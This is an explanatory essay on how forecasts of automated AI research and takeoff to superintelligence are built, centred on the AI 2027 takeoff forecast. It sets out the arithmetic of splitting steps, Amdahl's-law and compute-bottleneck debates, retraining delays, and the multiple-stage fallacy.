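# Does the level of detail in a scenario bias forecasts of automated AI research?

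## How forecasts of automated AI research are built, and what "detail" means

Automated AI research means AI systems improving AI without human researchers, from choosing experiments to running and interpreting them. Forecasters pay attention to it because it could create a feedback loop, in which an AI that does research well helps build a successor that does it better and faster. They want to know when AI will take over the research and how long the takeoff will then last. Takeoff is the period between AI taking over a large part of AI research and AI far exceeding human ability.

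AI research has not yet been fully automated, so forecasters have no past case to take the answer from. They usually make a coarse forecast by dividing the work into a few large steps, such as coding and choosing experiments, estimating each step and combining the estimates. They choose how many steps to use. A short list may leave out unlisted work, meaning subtasks that the project needs but the forecaster did not name, and this could make the forecast too fast or too confident. Whether it does depends partly on how the forecaster combines the steps.

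### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

A widely read example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superhuman AI as a story with dated events. Its numerical supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long takeoff would last. The supplement assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, holds the supply of computer chips fixed, and counts only improvements in software, meaning algorithms and data.

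Their path has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the coding for AI research as well as the best engineer, but much faster and in many copies. By the full definition, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research, which makes human researchers unnecessary. A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the superhuman AI researcher is twice the latter's lead over an AI equal to the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans in every cognitive task.

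Later forecasts from the same group use somewhat weaker milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a superhuman AI researcher has to match the best humans but no longer needs the thirtyfold speed and numbers. The dates have also changed, most recently in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all put the likely arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

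These are the central figures of the April 2025 forecast:

| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone (80% range) | Calendar time to next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
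| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – | – |

Human-only time is how long a step would take human researchers without AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company that has just reached a milestone but can't use the new AI for research, and they ask how many years it would take to reach the next milestone with the same staff and chips. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI produces as much progress as five weeks without it.

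Dividing human-only time by the multiplier gives calendar time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland used round numbers: three years of human work at five times the speed takes three-fifths of a year. The real calculation is a little more involved, because the multiplier climbs along the way as the AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate it exponentially. If H is the human-only time, and the multiplier rises from a to b by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work, then

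calendar time = (H / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

Four years of human work takes 0.40 years as the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The simulated median is 0.3 because it includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which leaves no gap to cross. The formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years for the other two gaps, as in the table. The three central human-only estimates add up to 118 years of work, which takes about thirteen months in the forecast.

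In estimating the human-only times, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the work might consist of only for the gap between coder and researcher, and even there they listed alternative cases rather than tasks. They gave a 15% chance that there is no gap, 25% that the missing skills need new training environments that use no more computing power than before (about 2 years), 30% that they need environments that use much more (about 5 years), and 30% that there is an unsolved scientific problem (also about 5 years). Combining the cases in which there is a gap gives roughly four years.

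The 19-year estimate assumes diminishing returns, with jumps of equal size requiring total research to grow by the same proportion. If ten years of research produce an AI equal to the company's median researcher and five more produce the superhuman AI researcher, total research grows by half during that jump. The next jump is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland reused the rule for the last gap, guessing that the jump is about one and a half times the size of the previous one. Neither estimate contains a list of tasks that somebody could lengthen.

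For the multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the work differently, into two activities. Experiment selection covers having ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply. Experiment implementation covers coding, running and monitoring. A superhuman coder masters implementation but leaves most of the selection to human scientists. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this division is a simplification. "A more realistic picture would be fractal," they write, with loops of work made up of smaller loops. In a small loop, a programmer drafts a feature, runs the code, checks whether it works and tries again. In a larger loop, several teams each do one small training run a week, after debugging on even smaller ones, and the best ideas go into the company's big run.

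AI research has no natural number of parts, and other modellers have divided it differently. According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch, split AI research into many tasks. Instead of making a separate estimate for each task, these modellers forecast one overall quantity, which is how much more effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to get from an AI that can do 20% of the tasks to one that can do all of them. The AI Futures Project's own newer model has two kinds of skill, coding and research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from results. Brendan Halstead, who works on that model, says in the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues that real AI research has "many more steps and interacting stages" than the model does.

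### Four kinds of detail

A forecast can become "more detailed" in at least four ways, and they do not all push it in the same direction.

Naming more subtasks makes a forecast later if they have to happen one after another, because their times add. A subtask that runs alongside the others adds time only if it finishes last. If AI speeds up a forgotten year of human work as much as everything else, that year adds about ten weeks at a multiplier of 5 and a day and a half at 250. A forgotten month of waiting that AI cannot shorten adds a month at any multiplier. So the size of the error depends more on whether AI can speed up what the forecaster forgot than on how much the forecaster forgot.

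A forecaster can also name more stages that must all succeed. The probabilities are then multiplied, so five stages at 80% each give 33% for the whole, and ten give 11%. Extra stages make an event look less likely, or push back the date at which it becomes likely. The multiplication is correct if each figure is the chance of that stage succeeding given that the earlier ones did. But someone who would put 80% on every stage, whether the list has five or ten, gets an answer that depends on the length of the list rather than on any belief about AI. The takeoff forecast contains little detail of this type. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the first milestone is reached and treat later difficulty as a long delay, with no separate chance of failure.

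Sources of speedup work the other way, because their factors multiply and a longer list makes takeoff faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman coder's multiplier by this method. With coding nearly instant, a company could for a while devote all its computing power to its most urgent project (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments where those are enough (1.2 to 2), waste less on bugs and unwatched runs (1.2 to 2), and test more variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). A factor of 0.8 to 1 allows for blind spots that identical copies would share. The product is 5.8, and they settled on 5. Three more factors of 1.2 would have raised the product from 5.8 to 10. For the superhuman AI researcher, a similar list gave 417, a method that leaned on surveys gave 26, and they chose 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland grant that the coder's list may omit useful items and also "other bottlenecks we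 are unaware of", so omissions could distort the result in either direction.

Another kind of detail is narrative, such as who steals whose model and in which month. Each added event can only lower the probability of the whole story, because the story is true only if every part is. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be concrete "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". On AXRP, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in the scenario.

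Two habits of storytelling can make the date of superintelligence in a scenario earlier than the one its authors believe in, although adding plot does not by itself move the date. The first is setting the story in the single most likely year, or mode. AI 2027 did this, and its authors' medians were somewhat later. The mode comes before the median when the possible dates extend far into the future. The second habit is choosing the most likely outcome at each point. Lifland's example is an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It has about even odds of happening at least once in two years, but a narrator who always picks the likelier outcome never includes it. Lifland was worried that such stories are too normal, but setbacks are also unlikely in any given month, and a story that leaves them all out will reach superintelligence too early.

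### Too early, or too narrow

Critics who call a forecast "overconfident" may mean that its median is too early or that its range is too narrow, which are separate faults. The median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI research will have been automated. The 80% range runs from the date at which that chance is 10% to the date at which it is 90%.

The takeoff forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, and its 80% range runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. One can fairly argue that the median is too early, but it is much harder to argue that the range is too narrow. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about some of the gaps. For the time from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, three of them together gave a median of one year, compared with 0.3 years in the takeoff forecast, and a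 range that ended at 2.1 years rather than 56, so they expected slower progress but were more certain about it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's range leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which they list among the things they lacked time to model. Every run of the simulation uses exactly 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, although their own breakdown for the superhuman coder allowed anything from 3.4 to 10. All the spread comes from the human-only times. That spread is modest for the gap between coder and researcher, so the published range for that gap is somewhat narrower than what they believed.

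People often correct both faults at once. The model in the August 2026 update gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and entered 60% and 80%, which makes the median later and a very long wait more probable.

A forecaster's track record can distinguish the two faults, but a single late milestone can't establish either. The medians are too early if events keep happening after them, and the 80% ranges are too narrow if far more than one event in five falls outside them, on either side.

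### What splitting a step does by arithmetic alone

Suppose that a forecaster learns nothing new about the work and merely divides one step into several. The forecast still changes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a lognormal distribution for the time between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, given that there is a gap at all. The logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so taking at least twice as long as the median is as likely as taking at most half as long. Doubling adds more years than halving removes, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side and its mean is above its median. The median of 4 years and 80% range of about 1.5 to 10 years imply a standard deviation of about 0.74 in the logarithm and a mean of 5.3 years.

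We can replace the step with four shorter ones, each with a median of 1 year and the same relative spread, which gives a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.6 years. If the four are independent, their sum has a median of about 4.8 years and a range of about 2.9 to 8.2. The chance of finishing within two years drops from 17% to about 1%, and the chance of needing more than ten years falls from 11% to about 4%.

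| Treatment of the four-year gap | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 4.0 years | 1.5 to 10 |
| Four steps, independent | 4.8 years | 2.9 to 8.2 |
| Twenty steps, independent | 5.2 years | 4.1 to 6.6 |
| Four steps, correlation 0.5 | 4.4 years | 2.1 to 9.4 |
| Four steps, correlation 0.8 | 4.2 years | 1.7 to 10 |

Splitting the work raises the median because medians, unlike means, don't add. The mean stays at 5.3 years however finely the forecaster splits the work. When many independent pieces make up the total, long and short ones partly cancel, so the distribution becomes more symmetric and the median moves up towards the mean. The median can't pass the mean, so splitting can raise this estimate by at most about a third. Any larger increase has to come from work that the original estimate left out.

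The takeoff forecast shows the same effect. Its three median gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole path is 13 months. Lifland gave another example on AXRP. His median dates for an automated coder and for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task were three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was about 1.25 years, because he was adding two long-tailed distributions.

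The range narrows because the parts are assumed to be independent, but the parts of a research project seldom are. Whatever slows the first part, such as scarce computing power or ideas that are harder to find than expected, will probably slow the others too. Long times then tend to occur together instead of being offset by short ones. At a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the four times, more than half of the narrowing disappears. At 0.8 the range is close to that of the original single step, and with perfect correlation it is identical. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a correlation of 0.8 between two human-only times, though the two spans overlap, which would raise the figure. Lifland also regards the time until coding automation and the speed of the takeoff after it as "quite correlated", since both depend on how much capability each unit of input produces. Accidents such as a software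 bug or a failed training run are closer to independent, so the narrower range is justified for them.

Moving from 4 to 4.8 years of human work adds only about a month of calendar time to this gap, at a multiplier rising from 5 to 25. The effect can be much larger when the estimate is more uncertain. If a lognormal's 80% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, its mean is five times the median, and splitting the estimate into enough independent parts could move the median most of the way to that mean. The 19-year gap, with its range of 2.3 to 380 years, is about that uncertain. But most of that uncertainty comes from a single unknown, how quickly returns to research diminish, which every part of the gap would share. Treating the parts as independent would make the median several times larger and the range much narrower without any new evidence about AI research.

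## The view that coarse forecasts leave out work and come out too fast

A forecaster who adds up the steps of a project can only include the ones that come to mind. Large projects usually turn out to need other steps, and each of those makes the job longer. Few overlooked shortcuts offset this extra time, because a planner who knew of a shortcut would already have put it in the plan. On this view, a forecast with four milestones and two kinds of research activity lists too few steps for such an enormous project, and it is probably too fast whatever its numbers are.

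The software engineer Steve Newman made this case in April 2025, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Newman pointed out that besides selecting and implementing experiments, an AI company collects and cleans data, designs evaluations, manages training runs, tests models for safety and has people try them out informally. He expected the list to grow. Legal analysis and business planning, for example, may each need their own methods for generating training data and grading answers, probably with help from experts in each field. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, and Newman doubted that a company could work around the hard ones. For example, faster coding won't improve a model's answers to subjective questions if nobody can tell good answers from bad ones.

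He also appealed to Hofstadter's law, a programmers' joke that a job always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. In a later essay, *When Decades Become Days*, he explained that once somebody has made an efficient plan for a complicated project, surprises are more likely to slow it down than to speed it up. Kokotajlo replied, in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, that this is basically the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks ran late. He thought the criticism was reasonable insofar as the group's forecasting looks like planning.

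It is hard to say how far this view applies to the AI 2027 forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not estimate the human-only times by adding up tasks, but they may still have pictured a simpler job than the real one and guessed too low. Experiments on unpacking test for this kind of error. Another member of the AI 2027 team gave Hofstadter's law little weight. That forecaster's median date for artificial general intelligence had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so adding time for surprises would have made the earlier forecast worse. Newman granted that this was evidence against applying the law, though he suspected that recent progress had also shown how many details remain.

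### Amdahl's law

The law in Newman's title comes from computer design. Suppose that a job takes one year and that a machine can speed up part of it. Let f be the fraction of the original time that the machine can't shorten, and let the rest run s times faster. The job now takes f years for the first part and (1 − f)/s years for the second, so

speedup of the whole = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If 5% of research time stays at human speed and the rest runs 25 times faster, the year's work takes 0.05 + 0.038 = 0.088 years, and the whole runs about 11 times faster. However fast the rest becomes, the total can't fall below 0.05 years, so the speedup never reaches 20. A small remainder hardly matters at the first multiplier in AI 2027, but it matters enormously at the last:

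| Share of work that stays at human speed | Rest 5 times faster | Rest 25 times faster | Rest 250 times faster | Rest 2,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 24 | 200 | 667 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 20 | 72 | 95 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 11 | 19 | 20 |

Newman called a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection". He thought even a fivefold speedup would be hard to achieve. If AI automates 80% of the work and does it instantly, the remaining 20% limits the speedup to fivefold, and shortages of chips and data would lower it further.

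Kokotajlo and Lifland meant 25 as the speed of the whole, after accounting for the bottlenecks they knew about, whereas these figures treat it as the speed of the accelerated part. They first imagined every researcher working 30 times as fast on the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of work. They estimated that this would cut progress per hour of work to 22% of its previous level, so researchers who are 30 times faster make only about 7 times the progress. They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the blind spots of near-identical copies, which gives 26. On their estimate, about 900 times as much labour produces about 25 times as much progress. Amdahl's formula gives the same result if just under 4% of the work stays at human speed.

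The multiplier of 25 already allows for the shortage of computing power, so a critic can't subtract that shortage again. But the evidence for the size of the allowance is thin. It comes mainly from a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their work to 60% of its current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at frontier companies depends more on computing power, and extrapolated from there. The allowance also covers only known bottlenecks. If an unlisted bottleneck keeps another 5% of research time at human speed, the multiplier falls from 25 to 11.

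Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the appeal to Amdahl's law. They argued that the law takes the amount of work as given, but better judgement can reduce the work needed. Even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, AI could still more than double progress by choosing much better experiments, because each one would yield more information. Newman replied that AI research consists of many different activities, and that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each. He also expected AI to learn to implement experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

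The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised the stronger objection that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, master even the tasks that no forecaster has named. In Newman's example, AI gives little help with ten of 200 activities, each of which makes up at least 0.1% of the work. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so they limit the speedup to a factor of 100. But an AI that meets the definition does all ten at least as well as a person and 30 times as fast, which raises the limit to 3,000.

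Newman accepted the point in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and instead questioned how long the milestones would take to reach. He argued that if a superhuman AI researcher has to master everything that goes into a better model, it is further away than the name suggests, and the human-only times may be too short. He asked for someone to list all the activities involved. Lifland replied that he had spent a lot of time on the subtasks of AI research early in the project and had found it less useful than thinking at a higher level, although he might have been doing it badly.

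### What AI can speed up, and what it can't

Newman's revised position is easier to defend, but it has much less effect on the length of takeoff. Suppose that Kokotajlo and Lifland's four years of human-only work between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher should have been 4.8. At a multiplier of 25, the missing 0.8 years of work takes about 12 days. If AI can't speed up that work at all, it takes more than nine months, over twice the time forecast for the entire gap. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of it, it takes about 40 days, 29 of them for the other tenth.

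Forgotten work causes a longer delay before takeoff, when AI provides little help and an extra year of human work delays the first milestone by most of a year. After takeoff, the argument needs examples of work that AI can't speed up. One of Newman's examples is feedback from the outside world. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, has improved its software over many years by watching its cars on real roads. When it rented a parking lot beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco, the idle cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night. Waymo discovered this problem only by running a large fleet. AI 2027 leaves no time for this kind of discovery, since its AIs become superhuman at everything from biology to corporate management almost entirely inside the laboratory.

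This objection is stronger against the last milestone than against the earlier ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in AI research, AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps. Biology may have to rely on slower and costlier feedback. An AI could therefore become a superhuman AI researcher without many field trials but still need them to become superhuman at other jobs.

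Forecasters did leave out one slow step, retraining. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that a company can apply improved algorithms "almost immediately" to train better AIs. Some improvements work at once, such as better prompts or cheaper ways of running a finished model. But a better training method helps only after someone trains a model with it, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. AI 2027 gives a median of about two months for its last gap, from superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, so the company would need much shorter training runs or a way to improve its existing model.

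Tom Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note published shortly before AI 2027. His median guess was that after full automation, the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of a training run, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train faster instead of to train a smarter model. It then needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

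Davidson got a much larger delay from a simple simulation. Without retraining, capabilities took about five months to reach infinity, which stands in for whatever their real limit would be. With retraining, they took about 16 months if the first training run lasted 100 days, and about ten if it lasted 30. The simulated company still has long training runs when its software is already improving ten times as fast as today, whereas the 20% figure assumes that companies have shortened their runs by then. So the error from leaving out retraining depends on how suddenly automation arrives. Davidson concluded that an explosion in under ten months was unlikely unless training runs became shorter beforehand, or companies found large improvements that needed no retraining.

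The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses "generation time" to mean the time the feedback loop takes to get from one AI to its successor. If it stays at three months, only two generations fit into half a year, however large an improvement each one makes. Capabilities can't approach infinity at a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord expects that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when companies could no longer shorten the generation time.

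The AI Futures Project's model did not account for retraining until August 2026, when the project began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly. The project reports that with this change, takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. This is the best single piece of evidence for the view that omissions make forecasts too fast, because experienced forecasters left out a real step and adding it slowed the forecast, as the view predicts. But Davidson had already published an analysis of retraining, so a check of the existing literature would have found the missing step without a longer list of tasks.

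### Allowances for unlisted work

The retraining episode also led to another change in the August 2026 forecast. Halstead reasoned that if the model had left out one slow step, it might be leaving out others, which he called "unknown serial bottlenecks", so he gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length. Takeoff here runs from the automated coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

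This correction is small. It lengthens a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months to six months and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model's probability of a takeoff in under six months were 20%, the floor would reduce it to 15%. The median would change only if it had been below six months.

Halstead also allowed for omissions that make the forecast too slow. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips, so Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. The minimum and maximum lengths together trim the distribution at both ends. Including a maximum suggests that Halstead did not assume omitted factors only cause delay.

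Lifland has repeatedly made a larger adjustment. When the AI 2027 timelines model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, he chose 2030 because he expected the model to have undiscovered faults. The model already contained an allowance for "other task difficulty gaps", but he didn't think it was enough. In December 2025 he moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032. According to AI Futures Project, his main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and a possible shortage of data. He lengthened his forecast again in August 2026, but by less, because the newer model had been tested more.

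He was somewhat encouraged by the record and wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than December 2028. But by November 2026, he and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, earlier than the date he had once thought too early for a superhuman coder. The definitions have become less demanding since then, but the forecast has moved too far for his original adjustment to count as a success.

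Lifland adjusts his takeoff forecast in the opposite direction, toward a faster takeoff. He agrees that unknown limitations probably make takeoff slower than the model's output, but thinks other omissions outweigh them. In December 2025 he raised the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. One reason was the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The other was that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs less computing power, a shift the model doesn't represent.

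The claim that surprises mostly cause delay is more convincing for the years before automation, when people do the work in familiar ways, than for takeoff. A planner may well have included every shortcut that people know how to take, but takeoff by definition adds a huge new workforce, and nobody has planned with such a workforce before. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that their list of ways a superhuman coder would help left out at least one, building richer and more varied training environments.

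### Whether experiment compute limits takeoff

Greenblatt thought that an argument like Newman's could still succeed if it were about experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. AI researchers can take over any task on the list, but they can't create chips by working harder. Everybody in the debate knows about this bottleneck, so a more detailed list wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about how far more and better labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Greenblatt guessed that much better research taste and perfect implementation could make experiments more than 100 times as useful with the same amount of compute.

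Davidson set out the problem with a formula from economics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let C be compute and L be research labour, with both equal to 1 today, and give them equal weight:

speed of software progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with C fixed at 1 the speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law with half the work stuck at its present speed. As ρ goes to zero, the formula approaches the square root of C × L, which has no ceiling. The last column below shows the speed with 900 times as much labour, the amount implied by AI 2027's definition of a superhuman AI researcher.

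| ρ | Highest possible speed | Speed with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | no limit | 30 |

Epoch argued that compute would stop a software-driven takeoff early. It used an estimate from American manufacturing of ρ, which measures how easily labour and machinery replace each other. At the estimated value of −0.4, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make progress only six times faster. Davidson puts economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between about 2 and 100 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factors of 7 for faster researchers and 3 for more numerous ones multiply to 21, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.06. They therefore counted compute as a bottleneck, but a much weaker one than economists have found elsewhere.

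Davidson doubts that the economic estimates apply to AI research. They come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by perhaps a factor of two, but a takeoff would change it by a factor of thousands or more. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency allows twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. And a company needs only one way to make progress that isn't limited by compute, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better software around an existing model.

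A sceptic can answer that small experiments don't count, because what works in a small model often fails in a large one. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. He also finds ceilings below 10 implausible after thinking through what researchers could do with unlimited help, but this is an intuition that a sceptic need not share. His own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0. He tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

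The first attempt to measure the relationship at AI companies produced two incompatible results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour can replace compute without limit and below 1 if there is a ceiling. (It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so Epoch's manufacturing figure is about 0.7.) They based the estimate on how much the mix of compute and staff changed when their relative prices changed. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, companies used far more of it per employee, and the estimate was 2.58.

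Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments the size of the companies' largest models instead of raw compute. Because the models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without also adding large experiments. A software-driven explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

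Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong.

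Readers of Davidson's article *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tried to do without such data. One argued in the comments that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude, and that if the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck by now, but neither has. Davidson accepted this as an argument against his main version of the formula. Someone pointed out in reply that relative prices had also changed by orders of magnitude, so companies would have changed the mix even if labour were a rather poor substitute for compute.

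Compute can also prevent an explosion without imposing a ceiling. Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort r. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in producing new ideas. More AI labour then increases only the remaining third of the input, which reduces the effective returns to about a third of those estimates, below 1.

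More recent work has not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and the compute for running and training models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves a full account of compute to future research. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and might learn to do it better. AI companies have much of the data that could help settle this, including how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI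 labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing it more directly, by assigning compute budgets at random and seeing how much smaller budgets hurt the research.

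## The view that longer lists of steps make forecasts too slow

Listing more steps can also make a forecast too slow, if the forecaster multiplies moderate probabilities for stages that must all succeed. In 2016 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". It can make almost anything seem improbable, including things that later happen.

### Silver's six stages

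Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and six halves multiplied together make 1.6%.

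By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%. Yudkowsky objected mainly to the 25%, and less to the low starting figure, since Trump surprised many people. He traced mistakes of this kind to three errors.

One problem is failing to condition later stages on earlier ones. Silver had to judge the fifth stage by imagining a world in which Trump had already passed four. A candidate who has done that is probably much stronger than he first seemed, so his chances at the fifth stage are better. Silver certainly knew to account for this, but Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds far less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens.

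People also avoid probabilities near 1. To agree with the markets, a forecaster needed to give about 90% to one of the remaining stages and 80% to the other, which would have seemed reckless to anyone who had read that people are usually overconfident.

The third error is to treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. For example, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage of Silver's forecast that the convention fight never took place, according to Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*. Yudkowsky thought this mattered little to Silver's forecast but had often seen the error elsewhere.

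The case is weak evidence against multiplying stages, because Silver also made the simpler mistake of setting the polls aside, which could have led him to underrate Trump with any method. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the poll analyst Sam Wang (2016) argued that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them like a pundit. Silver concluded that he should have started Trump at 10–12%. He was still at only 12 or 13% in early January, Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune*.

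### Why long lists give low answers

Few people can confidently tell whether a stage has an 80% or a 95% chance of happening, but raising each of ten stages from 80% to 95% raises the chance that all ten happen from 11% to 60%.

| Chance of passing each stage | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

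Suppose the right probability for some event is 90%, and a sceptic divides it into 24 requirements. Each requirement then needs a probability of about 99.6% for the product to be 90%. A cautious reader who gives each one 95% will get 29% for the event.

Errors in such a chain don't cancel out, because no probability can exceed 1. If each of ten stages has a true 98% chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is 82%. Overrating every stage can raise that estimate to 100% at most, while underrating every stage by ten percentage points lowers it to 28%.

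The multiplication itself is valid by the chain rule of probability, which holds for all events, however closely related. For three stages,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The difficulty lies in estimating the later terms.

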